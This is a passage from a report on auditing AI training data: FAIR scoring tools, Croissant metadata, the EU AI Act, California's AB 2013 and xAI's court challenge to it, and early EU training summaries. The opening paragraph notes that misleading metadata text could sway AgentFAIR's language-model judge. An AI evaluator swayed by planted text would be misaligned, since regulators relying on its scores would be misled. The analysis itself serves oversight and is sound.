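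A regulator could avoid most of the inconsistency by naming one tool and one version. But a company facing a fine might try to trick the tool, which researchers have little reason to do and the tool's designers did not plan for. AgentFAIR uses a language model to judge the metadata, and Chen and Pai warn that text on the landing page can influence the model. They have not tested AgentFAIR against deliberately misleading metadata.

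### A secret corpus with good paperwork

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, obtains a DOI for its web crawl of 8 billion pages, lists the crawl in a public registry and writes a long machine-readable description with a provenance record. The DOI leads to a login page that admits only Larkfield's staff, and the licence reads "for use by Larkfield only".

In another invented example, a university group releases 50 million web pages as plain text files. Anyone can download them from the group's website, but the only documentation is a two-line note. The dataset has no permanent identifier, registry entry or licence.

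| FAIR item | Larkfield's closed crawl | The open corpus |
|---|---|---|
| F1: permanent identifier | Met | Not met; the web address may change |
| F2: rich metadata | Met | Not met |
| F3: data's identifier in the metadata | Met | Not met |
| F4: entry in a searchable index | Met | Not met |
| A1: retrieval through a standard protocol | Met, for those with a login | Met |
| A1.1: open and free protocol | Met | Met |
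| A1.2: protocol allows checks on users | Met, by the login | Met, though the group makes no checks |
| A2: metadata outlive the data | Promised | Not met |
| I1: formal, shared language | Met | Not met |
| I2: vocabularies that follow FAIR | Partly met | Not met |
| I3: stated links to other data | Met | Not met |
| R1: many accurate and relevant attributes | Outsiders cannot tell | Not met |
| R1.1: clear licence | Met; it excludes everyone else | Not met |
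| R1.2: detailed provenance | Met | Not met |
| R1.3: standards of the field | Met | Partly met, by the file format |

On this reading, Larkfield's secret crawl meets 12 of the 15 items and the open corpus meets three. If Larkfield's provenance record were false, and a tenth of the pages had come from a collection of pirated books, no entry in Larkfield's column would change. Larkfield would be in breach of R1, which requires accurate attributes, but an outsider would need the data or the crawler's logs to find out.

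An auditor could do far more with the open corpus. Anyone could count its pages, search it for medical records or look for benchmark questions. But because the corpus is poorly documented, an auditor could not tell from the files when the group collected the pages or what it had removed.

A real tool might score Larkfield lower than this table does. F-UJI accepts "restricted" as a stated level of access, but three of its metrics concern the data files themselves, and its licence test looks for a standard licence. AgentFAIR gives its top mark on A1.1 only for access that is open and free. These penalties would narrow the gap, but Larkfield could still do well on the many tests that involve only metadata.

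### What an auditor could use

The score is a poor guide to whether a disclosure is true, but several of the FAIR items would save an auditor a lot of work. If every dataset had an identifier, an auditor with access to Larkfield's premises could match each dataset to its contracts, training logs and stored files. With machine-readable records, the auditor could also search for, say, every source collected after a certain date.

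Provenance records give the auditor specific statements to test. If Larkfield records that version 7 of a filter removed 2 billion pages in June, the auditor can ask for version 7 and rerun it.

A2 may be the most useful item for closed data. If Larkfield had deleted its users' conversations but kept the metadata, an auditor could still learn how many conversations there had been, when Larkfield collected them and which filter it had applied, and could compare those details with backup logs. Few data holders seem ready to guarantee that they will keep metadata after the data are deleted. Chen and Pai gave none of the 50 datasets they scored full marks on A2, and the average was 1.14 out of 3.

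A FAIR assessment starts from a dataset's identifier, so it cannot show that Larkfield's list of datasets is complete. A dataset that Larkfield never registered would have no score, and leaving out its worst-documented dataset would raise its average. The licence item covers what other people may do with the data, so it does not settle whether Larkfield acted lawfully, for example whether it had the right to copy the pages. FAIR also does not assess safety, so a well-catalogued collection of protocols for growing dangerous viruses could earn full marks.

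### From physics data to language models

*A FAIR and AI-ready Higgs boson decay dataset* (Chen, Huerta and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to apply FAIR to data for AI. It assessed simulated particle collisions that the CERN laboratory had already released openly for machine learning. The dataset passed 13 of 16 checks and partly passed the other three. Its metadata were sparse, for example, and some physics terms had no entry in a suitable vocabulary. The researchers compared their results with the Australian questionnaire and asked FAIR experts to validate them. The dataset passed the check on access controls because it was open to everyone, whereas Larkfield passes the same check by denying everyone access.

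*Making Machine Learning Datasets and Models FAIR for HPC* (2022) combined F-UJI's automated tests with manual scoring against the Research Data Alliance's indicators. In *FAIR Enough* (2024), Raza, Ding and colleagues wrote a checklist for language-model training data. They added items that the original principles lack, including compliance with privacy regulations and an assessment of possible biases and effects on society. They also listed open-access platforms under accessibility, which is stricter than FAIR.

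Raza and colleagues tried the checklist on their own dataset of more than 50,000 items from news feeds and websites, built to study bias. The dataset was small, labelled and public, so it posed few of the problems of a frontier developer's web crawl. Their evidence for accessibility included a readability test, which suggested that someone with about eight years of schooling could follow most of the texts. But accessibility in FAIR concerns how people obtain the data, not how easily they can read it. If researchers who support FAIR can interpret accessibility this loosely, a company's lawyers presumably could too.

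### Croissant

The most substantial recent work concerns Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets so that software can find and load them. *Croissant* (2024) introduced it as an extension of Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a further extension for responsible AI, with fields for details such as the data's collection, labelling and limitations. Many of these fields resemble datasheet questions with answers that software can read.

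Dataset publishers have adopted Croissant quickly. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026), the consortium that maintains the format, counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and reported that Common Crawl, a large public web archive, had adopted the latest version. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, already required a Croissant file with each dataset submission. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) added a minimum set of responsible-AI fields in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* and said that the conference would flag submissions that lacked these fields during review.

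Even a mandatory form can get thin answers. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, used a language model to look for the format's 30 fields in 602 papers about public datasets, and had people check the results for 102 of them. The papers documented 19.2 fields on average. More than 90 per cent covered limitations and intended uses, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period, which an auditor would need to match a crawl with its logs. The checkers also disagreed about whether a dataset's publisher was the website that hosted it, the venue where the paper appeared or the authors' employer. A law that borrowed these fields would have to define them much more precisely.

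Version 1.1 of Croissant can record provenance for a whole dataset, a single file or an individual value, including what it derives from, what process produced it and who was responsible. It can also carry codes for permitted uses, such as "non-commercial". MLCommons describes the result as a "detailed audit trail" that helps users verify quality and compliance. That claim is too strong for closed data, because Larkfield would write the trail itself. Software that validates a Croissant file can check that an entry has the right form, but not that the crawl it describes took place. A code for permitted use also doesn't show whether Larkfield respected the restriction.

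Checksums are firmer evidence. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different one. If Larkfield had published checksums before training, an auditor could later confirm that the stored files were unchanged. Croissant strongly recommends checksums for datasets with numbered versions but does not require them. The opening example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) has a 32-character value in a field meant for a SHA-256 checksum, which has 64 characters. The mismatch is harmless in an illustration and easy to spot from the length, but someone would need the file to detect a wrong value of the right length.

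The specification's advice on datasets that keep growing is a more serious problem for audits. It recommends leaving checksums off files that are still changing and keeping the same version number when newer data arrive in the same structure. This is convenient for users of daily share price data, but two models trained months apart could cite the same version of a web crawl and have learned from different pages. An auditor would need Larkfield to freeze a copy of the data for each training run and record a checksum for every file in it.

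A company can produce such a record while keeping its data secret. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates Croissant metadata on the data holder's own computer, for medical and commercial data that the holder is not allowed to upload. The tool calculates a checksum for every file and can export the metadata without the data. On a laptop, it processed almost 10 gigabytes of hospital records in about 13 seconds. At that speed, and assuming six bytes a word, it would process Larkfield's 4.6 trillion words in roughly ten hours. But the tool describes whichever folder Larkfield gives it, and its output doesn't show whether the model was trained on those files.

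### Using FAIR in law

It would be unfair to fault FAIR for failing to detect Larkfield's pirated books. Its defenders can reply that nobody designed it to certify anything. Devaraju and Huber acknowledge that the principles do not explicitly address data quality, and they built F-UJI for repositories that wanted to track their own progress. Raza and colleagues also accept that FAIR does not guarantee quality or validity, and add that it may conflict with intellectual property and commercial interests.

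The same reply is a good reason to keep FAIR scores out of legal tests of compliance. A law that simply required "FAIR" training data would let companies choose among tools whose scores for the same dataset can differ by more than 70 points. If the law set a pass mark, Larkfield might clear it while the university group failed, and the group's easiest remedy might be to stop releasing data. Worse, a company could present a high score as evidence of responsible conduct, and a court unfamiliar with the tools might believe it.

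Lawmakers could still make individual FAIR items compulsory. They could require an identifier for every dataset a developer acquires, including those it later rejects, and a frozen version of the data, with checksums, for each training run. They could also require developers to keep the metadata for a fixed number of years after deleting the data. The law would also have to give an examiner access and penalize false entries.

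Automated tools could then do the limited but useful job of screening filings before an auditor reads them. AgentFAIR took about 18 minutes and five US cents of language-model use per dataset, so a regulator could afford to check every filing for dead identifiers and empty licence fields and return the defective ones.

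## Laws and court rulings on disclosing training data

To turn a datasheet into a legal duty, lawmakers have to decide who must answer the questions, who may read the answers, and what happens when an answer is false. Under the EU AI Act, a supervisor can demand documents and impose large fines. California's AB 2013 requires answers on twelve topics but does not name anyone to check them. Neither law requires an independent auditor to examine a frontier model's training data.

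### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act mentions datasheets in Annex IV, which is not aimed at frontier models. The annex lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Where relevant, providers must describe their data requirements "in terms of datasheets" covering the training methods and the datasets. The Act does not define a datasheet or refer to Gebru and colleagues, so a provider could presumably use a form with far fewer than their fifty questions.

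Providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, must also keep the documentation listed in Annex XI and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

| | Annex IV | Annex XI | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models |
| What it says about training data | Provenance, scope and main characteristics; how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | Type, provenance and number of data points; how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them; checks for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases | The main sources of content, on a fixed template |
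| Who reads it | National authorities and, for some systems, an outside assessment body | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Anyone |
| When the duty starts | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |

The Annex IV duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it. When it takes effect, most providers will assess their own compliance, because the Act requires an outside assessment only for certain systems.

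Annex XI of the EU AI Act comes closest to an auditor's list of questions. It requires the developer to explain how it chose its data and to describe its checks for bad sources, which many public disclosures leave out. But the developer writes the answers, and a novelist or an independent researcher has no right to read them.

### How the EU template protects secrets

The Act requires the public summary to be "sufficiently detailed", but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start) says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and mentions the need to protect trade secrets. The European Commission tried to reconcile these aims in a template it published in July 2025.

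The template asks for more detail about publicly available data than about licensed or other private data. Providers name the large public datasets they used. For web crawls, they list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken, though small companies list a smaller share. For licensed material, they need only state whether they have commercial licences and what kinds of content these cover, without naming the publishers. They describe other private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are already publicly known.

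If the invented developer Larkfield had crawled 40 million domains, it would have to list about four million of them. The list would be useful to a newspaper, which could look for its own domain and compare the result with its server logs, which record visits from crawlers. But a newspaper missing from the list may still have been crawled, because the list leaves out 90 per cent of the crawled domains. A novelist would have more trouble, since a pirated copy of her book could be on any of the four million listed sites.

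Developers use the template to report data size in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Larkfield's 4.6 trillion words would be roughly 6 trillion tokens. Larkfield could understate that figure a thousandfold and still be in the same range. The template does not cover how heavily the developer weighted each source in training.

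### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whereas datasheets carry no comparable penalty.

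The office's right to see the data itself is less clear. Article 92 mentions access to the model and its source code but not to training data. The office could argue that a sample of the data counts as information it needs under Article 91, but Larkfield's lawyers would probably dispute this. The rules for high-risk systems are more explicit. Article 74 entitles national authorities to full access to the training datasets, where relevant and as far as their task requires. It is uncertain how far that right would extend if a company built a hiring tool on someone else's frontier model.

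Under another recital, the office should monitor whether providers have a copyright policy and have published a summary, but it should not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The novelist could therefore complain that Larkfield's summary was defective, but she should not expect the office to search the corpus for her book.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have drafted the necessary documentation by then. Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative. Mätzler also reports that the office put extra questions to providers whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. These questions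 concerned Article 55, which covers model evaluation, systemic risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It is not yet clear whether the requests asked about training data.

The office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. These may be its best means of checking whether disclosures are complete, since an engineer who loaded an undisclosed dataset would know it was missing from Larkfield's documents.

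### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who offer Californians generative AI systems released since January 2022, even free of charge. The law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for models with downloadable weights (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It does exempt certain systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before releasing a system or a substantial update.

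The summary must address twelve topics, which appear in the excerpts from a court ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The table paraphrases each topic and gives a short answer that Larkfield might use. No court has decided whether answers this short would comply.

| Topic | Larkfield's answer | What would prove it false |
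|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | "The public web, publishers, our users and our own models" | A source outside all four groups |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | "They improve its general abilities" | Almost nothing |
| Number of data points; ranges allowed | "More than 1 billion" | A lower count |
| Types of data points | "Text and code" | Images in the stored files |
| Copyrighted, trademarked or patented data | "Some may be protected" | Almost nothing |
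| Purchased or licensed datasets | "Some are licensed" | The absence of any licence |
| Personal information | "Yes" | Almost nothing, for a web crawl |
| Aggregate consumer information | "No" | A file of consumer statistics |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "We removed duplicates to improve quality" | Large numbers of duplicates in the final version |
| Period of collection | "From 2019, and continuing" | Earlier dates in the crawler's logs |
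| Dates of first use | "From 2022" | Earlier dates in the training logs |
| Use of synthetic data | "Yes" | The absence of any synthetic data |

The answers about dates are the most useful to an auditor, who could check them against the logs. Several of the others are true but so broad that an auditor could test almost nothing in them. The answers might not even mention the contractors who wrote Larkfield's programming tasks, since Larkfield could count the tasks as its own data.

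Broad answers are also the safest for a developer. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, where a duty to declare sesame led manufacturers to list it as an ingredient more often, because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. Larkfield similarly risks little by saying that its data may include personal and copyrighted material.

### Who would enforce AB 2013

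The law does not name a regulator or provide for audits. It would probably be enforced under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the state's Attorney General to sue companies over unlawful business practices. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted each system once, a developer with ten non-compliant systems would owe at most $25,000. A court order to publish a better summary might worry the developer more than the penalty.

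Private lawsuits would add little pressure. Shen and colleagues explain that a person suing would need to have lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, rather than because the developer used their work. A successful plaintiff could obtain a court order or restitution, but no civil penalty. A novelist whose book was used in training would therefore do better to sue for copyright infringement. The risk of a copyright suit gives developers another reason to say little, because a frank summary could help prove the novelist's case, and the penalties for infringement can far exceed those for an inadequate summary.

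Shen and colleagues recommend that transparency laws name a primary agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. AB 2013 falls short on each count, though Popular AI reports that the California Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. Shen and colleagues doubt that the state has the technical expertise to check whether a summary is accurate, and money for monitoring would not necessarily provide that expertise.

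Food labelling suggests what may happen without routine checks. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, 48 per cent of products had labels with incorrect vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Its inspectors could buy the food and test it in a laboratory, but nobody can do that with Larkfield's web crawl.

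### xAI's challenge

xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short disclosure of its own. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked a federal court in California to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against the company until the case was decided. It argued that the law forces the company to speak, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to obey.

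Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the threat of enforcement was credible because the company had complied only in part and the state had declined to rule out action against it. But he found that xAI had not shown that any of its three arguments was likely to succeed. The ruling covers only temporary relief, and the constitutional questions remain open.

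xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that it had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. xAI argues that AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, makes it publish facts it would rather keep private. It also argues that the law's exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour developers whose purposes California approves of. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers this second argument weak because an exemption for defence systems does not obviously favour one viewpoint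 over another.

Much of the dispute is about how strictly a court should review the law. American courts use several tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
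| Relaxed review, from *Zauderer* (1985) | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and several of its supporters |

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information about a product they may decide to use. He chose the middle test because commercial speech has less protection than political speech. xAI had quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" to suggest that California wanted to influence its models' output. Bernal replied that the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that the law's text contained nothing meant to control model output.

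California defends this view on appeal. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta calling the summaries "classic commercial speech". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a friend-of-the-court brief that 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summaries with ingredient labels and asks for the relaxed test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours relaxed review for laws that promote accurate information about products.

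xAI's most practical objection is that the summaries do not help consumers. It says that people judge a chatbot by how well it works, and that test results from developers or outside certifiers are far more useful to them than information about datasets. Researchers who support California disagree. They told the appeals court that hidden training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark questions, and that such problems "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

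The researchers are right about the limits of testing, but AB 2013 would not reveal most of these problems either, because its twelve topics do not include illegal material or overlap with benchmarks. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mentions parents who worry that a chatbot learned from datasets known to contain images of child abuse. To tell those parents anything useful, a developer would have to name its datasets instead of describing them as "publicly available internet data".

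Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could use the summaries. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on this issue, and that the litigation might yet show that the summaries were of limited use or that the law required more than necessary.

That last possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to audit under AB 2013. California is defending the law as a source of information for consumers. Few consumers need a file's checksum, a filter's version number or the weight of each source in training, but an auditor would want all three. Under the middle test, a court might decide that requiring developers to publish these details goes beyond what is needed to inform consumers. To justify the requirement, the state would probably need to give a different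 reason, such as preventing catastrophic misuse, and show that the details serve that purpose.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a regulator, that trade secrets can count as property. In California, a trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret.

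xAI claims three kinds of secret: the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods for cleaning them. It offers the example of a company training a model on legal documents. Most developers would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious source could gain an advantage, which it would lose as soon as it named the source. The company says that its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and that only those who need a dataset can reach it. It adds that AB 2013 offers no way to mark anything as confidential.

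xAI puts the argument in two forms. The right to keep others out is the essence of a trade secret, so on its first theory any forced publication is a taking. On the second, a court weighs the economic damage, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI says it began developing models in early 2023, almost a year before lawmakers introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose its secrets.

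xAI's argument that it expected secrecy is stronger for its older models. Sokhansanj points out that applying the law to earlier models could help xAI's claim, because a company that knows about a disclosure duty in advance has less reason to expect secrecy. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July. Even if xAI could keep its older secrets, it would have a harder time explaining why it expected the same protection for data it acquired after the law was passed.

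California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Bernal found the claim too abstract for the same reason. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to PPC Land, xAI acknowledged that many developers use some of the same datasets, and it did not say that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

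xAI could try to repair this part of its case. Courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so the company could describe a particular dataset to the judge without revealing it to rivals. It might still struggle to show that a high-level summary would give the secret away.

In its motion, xAI also cites court orders that protect AI developers' data from public disclosure during lawsuits, as evidence that training data are valuable. These orders are meant to let the other side's lawyers and experts examine confidential material. They could therefore help supporters of audits, because they suggest that a developer can let a few outsiders see its data under strict conditions without losing its secrets.

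### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. xAI complains that AB 2013 never defines "dataset" or "data point", and that a high-level summary might mean "100 words or 100 pages". The twelve topics are a minimum, so a developer cannot be sure what else to include. It is also unclear which datasets count, because the law refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which could be a much larger group.

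Bernal was not persuaded at this stage. He observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He postponed the question of how training differs from development until the court had more evidence about what lawmakers intended and how the industry uses the terms. The appeals judges may be more concerned. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

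A disclosure law can be clear enough to satisfy the Constitution but too vague for an audit. The Constitution requires the law to give Larkfield fair warning, meaning a reasonable idea of what to publish. An auditor also needs to know exactly what counts as a data point and whether the summary should include datasets that engineers tested and rejected. The Attorney General could settle these questions by issuing guidance, but had not done so when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026.

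### Secrecy against detail

A developer's claim to trade secrecy gets stronger as a summary of its training data becomes more useful to auditors. The legal research group LawAI notes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for general information that reveals little about their strategy. This distinction helps California as long as the summaries stay general.

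Larkfield could describe its news archive as "licensed news content" and reveal little. An auditor would prefer a description such as "20 million articles from one named publisher, in the version stored on 3 March 2026, used ten times in the final training run", because the auditor could check each part against a contract, a stored file or a training log. But a rival could also learn from it which publisher to approach, and could infer from the ten uses that the articles were probably worth paying for.

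Unlike xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued, and both have posted summaries. Sokhansanj calls these high-level and general, particularly OpenAI's. If the Attorney General accepts them as sufficient, xAI will find it hard to argue that compliance destroys its trade secrets, but acceptance would also set a low standard for all developers. If the Attorney General instead demands enough detail for an audit, that might give xAI the concrete example its case has lacked.

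Lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict by requiring a general summary for the public and a detailed file for a regulator or auditor, who would have to keep it confidential. The EU already does something similar with its public summary and Annex XI. California took a partial step in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI safety, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve that can reduce exposure to trade-secret claims, but acknowledges that it may weaken transparency.

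When the file is confidential, outsiders cannot correct its errors, and a newspaper cannot discover from it that Larkfield used its articles. Outsiders also have to trust the regulator to examine the file competently, and the regulator would need staff who could do that. For secret data, though, a confidential file seems a better basis for an audit than a longer public summary.

### Laws that require outside audits

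Illinois is the first American state to require regular outside audits of frontier AI companies. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. AB 2013 does not require companies to hire an outside auditor.

It is unclear whether audits under Illinois's SB 315 will examine training data. The bill resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A safety framework is a company's account of how it will identify and reduce severe risks from its models. If the Illinois audits mainly compare a company's conduct with its framework, training data will matter only where the framework includes a commitment about it.

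If Larkfield promised in its framework to remove protocols for growing dangerous viruses from its web crawl, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the filter, its logs and a sample of the remaining pages. If Larkfield instead relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the auditor could complete the audit without examining the crawl. Larkfield would therefore have a reason to promise as little as possible about its data. In either case, the audit would probably exclude consent, copyright and contractors' pay, because they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

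The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, makes a reasonable argument for including the data. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency about the data, nobody can tell whether a developer has done so. AB 2013 helps only slightly with this, since Larkfield could truthfully write that it "filtered the data for safety" after removing a handful of pages. Illinois auditors could find out much more if the state told them to test such claims against the corpus.

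The appeal over AB 2013 could also affect these laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI would endanger the transparency requirements in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. A ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would probably threaten them less. Some of AB 2013's supporters think xAI is unlikely to win but worry about how far a ruling in its favour might reach.

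The Supreme Court could also change the rules. Bernal relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision about disclosures by drug companies. xAI (2026) argued in a Supreme Court brief in that case that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning undermined constitutional rights that companies depend on.

Audits may be easier to defend against a free-speech objection than public summaries are. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, which he distinguished from a duty to report to the government. If an auditor reads Larkfield's logs in a locked room, the company does not have to tell its customers anything. If a law required Larkfield to publish any of the findings, however, the objection could return.

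## What developers have published

The EU and California both let developers write their own training-data disclosures, which vary widely in detail. A few small groups with open models have filled in nearly every field of the EU template, while some of the largest companies covered California's twelve topics in a few sentences.

### How companies respond to the questions

When Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid those about law and ethics. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and three other American universities, offers more recent evidence about whole companies by scoring AI developers on what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to report on 100 points about their most important model for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.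 Each company had four weeks, or up to six on request, to collect answers from its internal teams and decide what to release.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that only seven companies agreed to take part. That was 30 per cent of those contacted, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to other businesses. The third excuse looks weak, because the three highest-scoring companies also sell to other businesses.

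Companies also left out facts that they were willing to disclose. Wan and colleagues sent provisional scores to all 13 companies in the final index. Six of them had submitted nothing, so the researchers had searched their public documents instead. On average, each company then clarified, corrected or added to 18.9 of its 100 answers, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A gap in a first filing is therefore poor evidence of concealment, and an auditor should ask again before drawing conclusions.

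A developer that rents computers may not know how much energy they used, and a contract may forbid a developer to describe a dataset. The index now usually gives credit to a company that says so and explains who has the information or what the contract forbids. An auditor could use the same rule, since the explanation would identify a supplier or contract to look into next.

### Scoring the first EU summaries

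Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, built a scoring system for the summaries of training content that the EU AI Act requires. An earlier analysis of AI documentation on Hugging Face, which they cite, gave them reason to expect poor results. It found that only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card, a short document that describes a model and its uses.

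They broke the EU template into 242 metrics, each of which tests one small thing. The provider's name and its contact details, for instance, count separately. Scraped data account for 46 of the metrics and user data for 14, while 30 concern the document as a whole, such as whether people can find and open it. The scoring has four steps:

1. An evaluator gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, and multiplies the mark by a weight for importance.
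2. Within each of eight sections, the evaluator averages the marks for six qualities: clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension.
3. The first four qualities make up the section's score for transparency, and the last two its score for usefulness.
4. Averages over the sections give two percentages for the whole summary, which the evaluator converts to letter grades.

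Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers who went beyond the minimum. They dropped questions that did not apply, such as follow-up questions about synthetic data for a model trained without any.

They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. By 12 January 2026 they had found four labelled summaries from smaller organisations, and a similarly structured Microsoft document that did not mention the EU duty.

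| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus family | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The totals do not quite match the method as described. For example, a plain average of SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness would be 70 per cent instead of 86, which would put SmolLM3 below Bielik. Small differences between the top four probably mean little, but Microsoft's document comes last by a wide margin on either calculation.

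Most of the faults in the other four summaries were easy to fix. SmolLM3's lacked a field about synthetic data and was published on a web page that was hard to save. Bielik's referred readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets. Bria's gave contact details for the company's EU representative but not for the company. Bria AI also had less to explain because it reported training only on licensed data, and the template calls for relatively little information about such data.

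Microsoft's document was missing whole sections, including the one on user data. The company answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to be an EU summary. The low score therefore suggests that the document would fail as a summary, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft tried to write one and failed.

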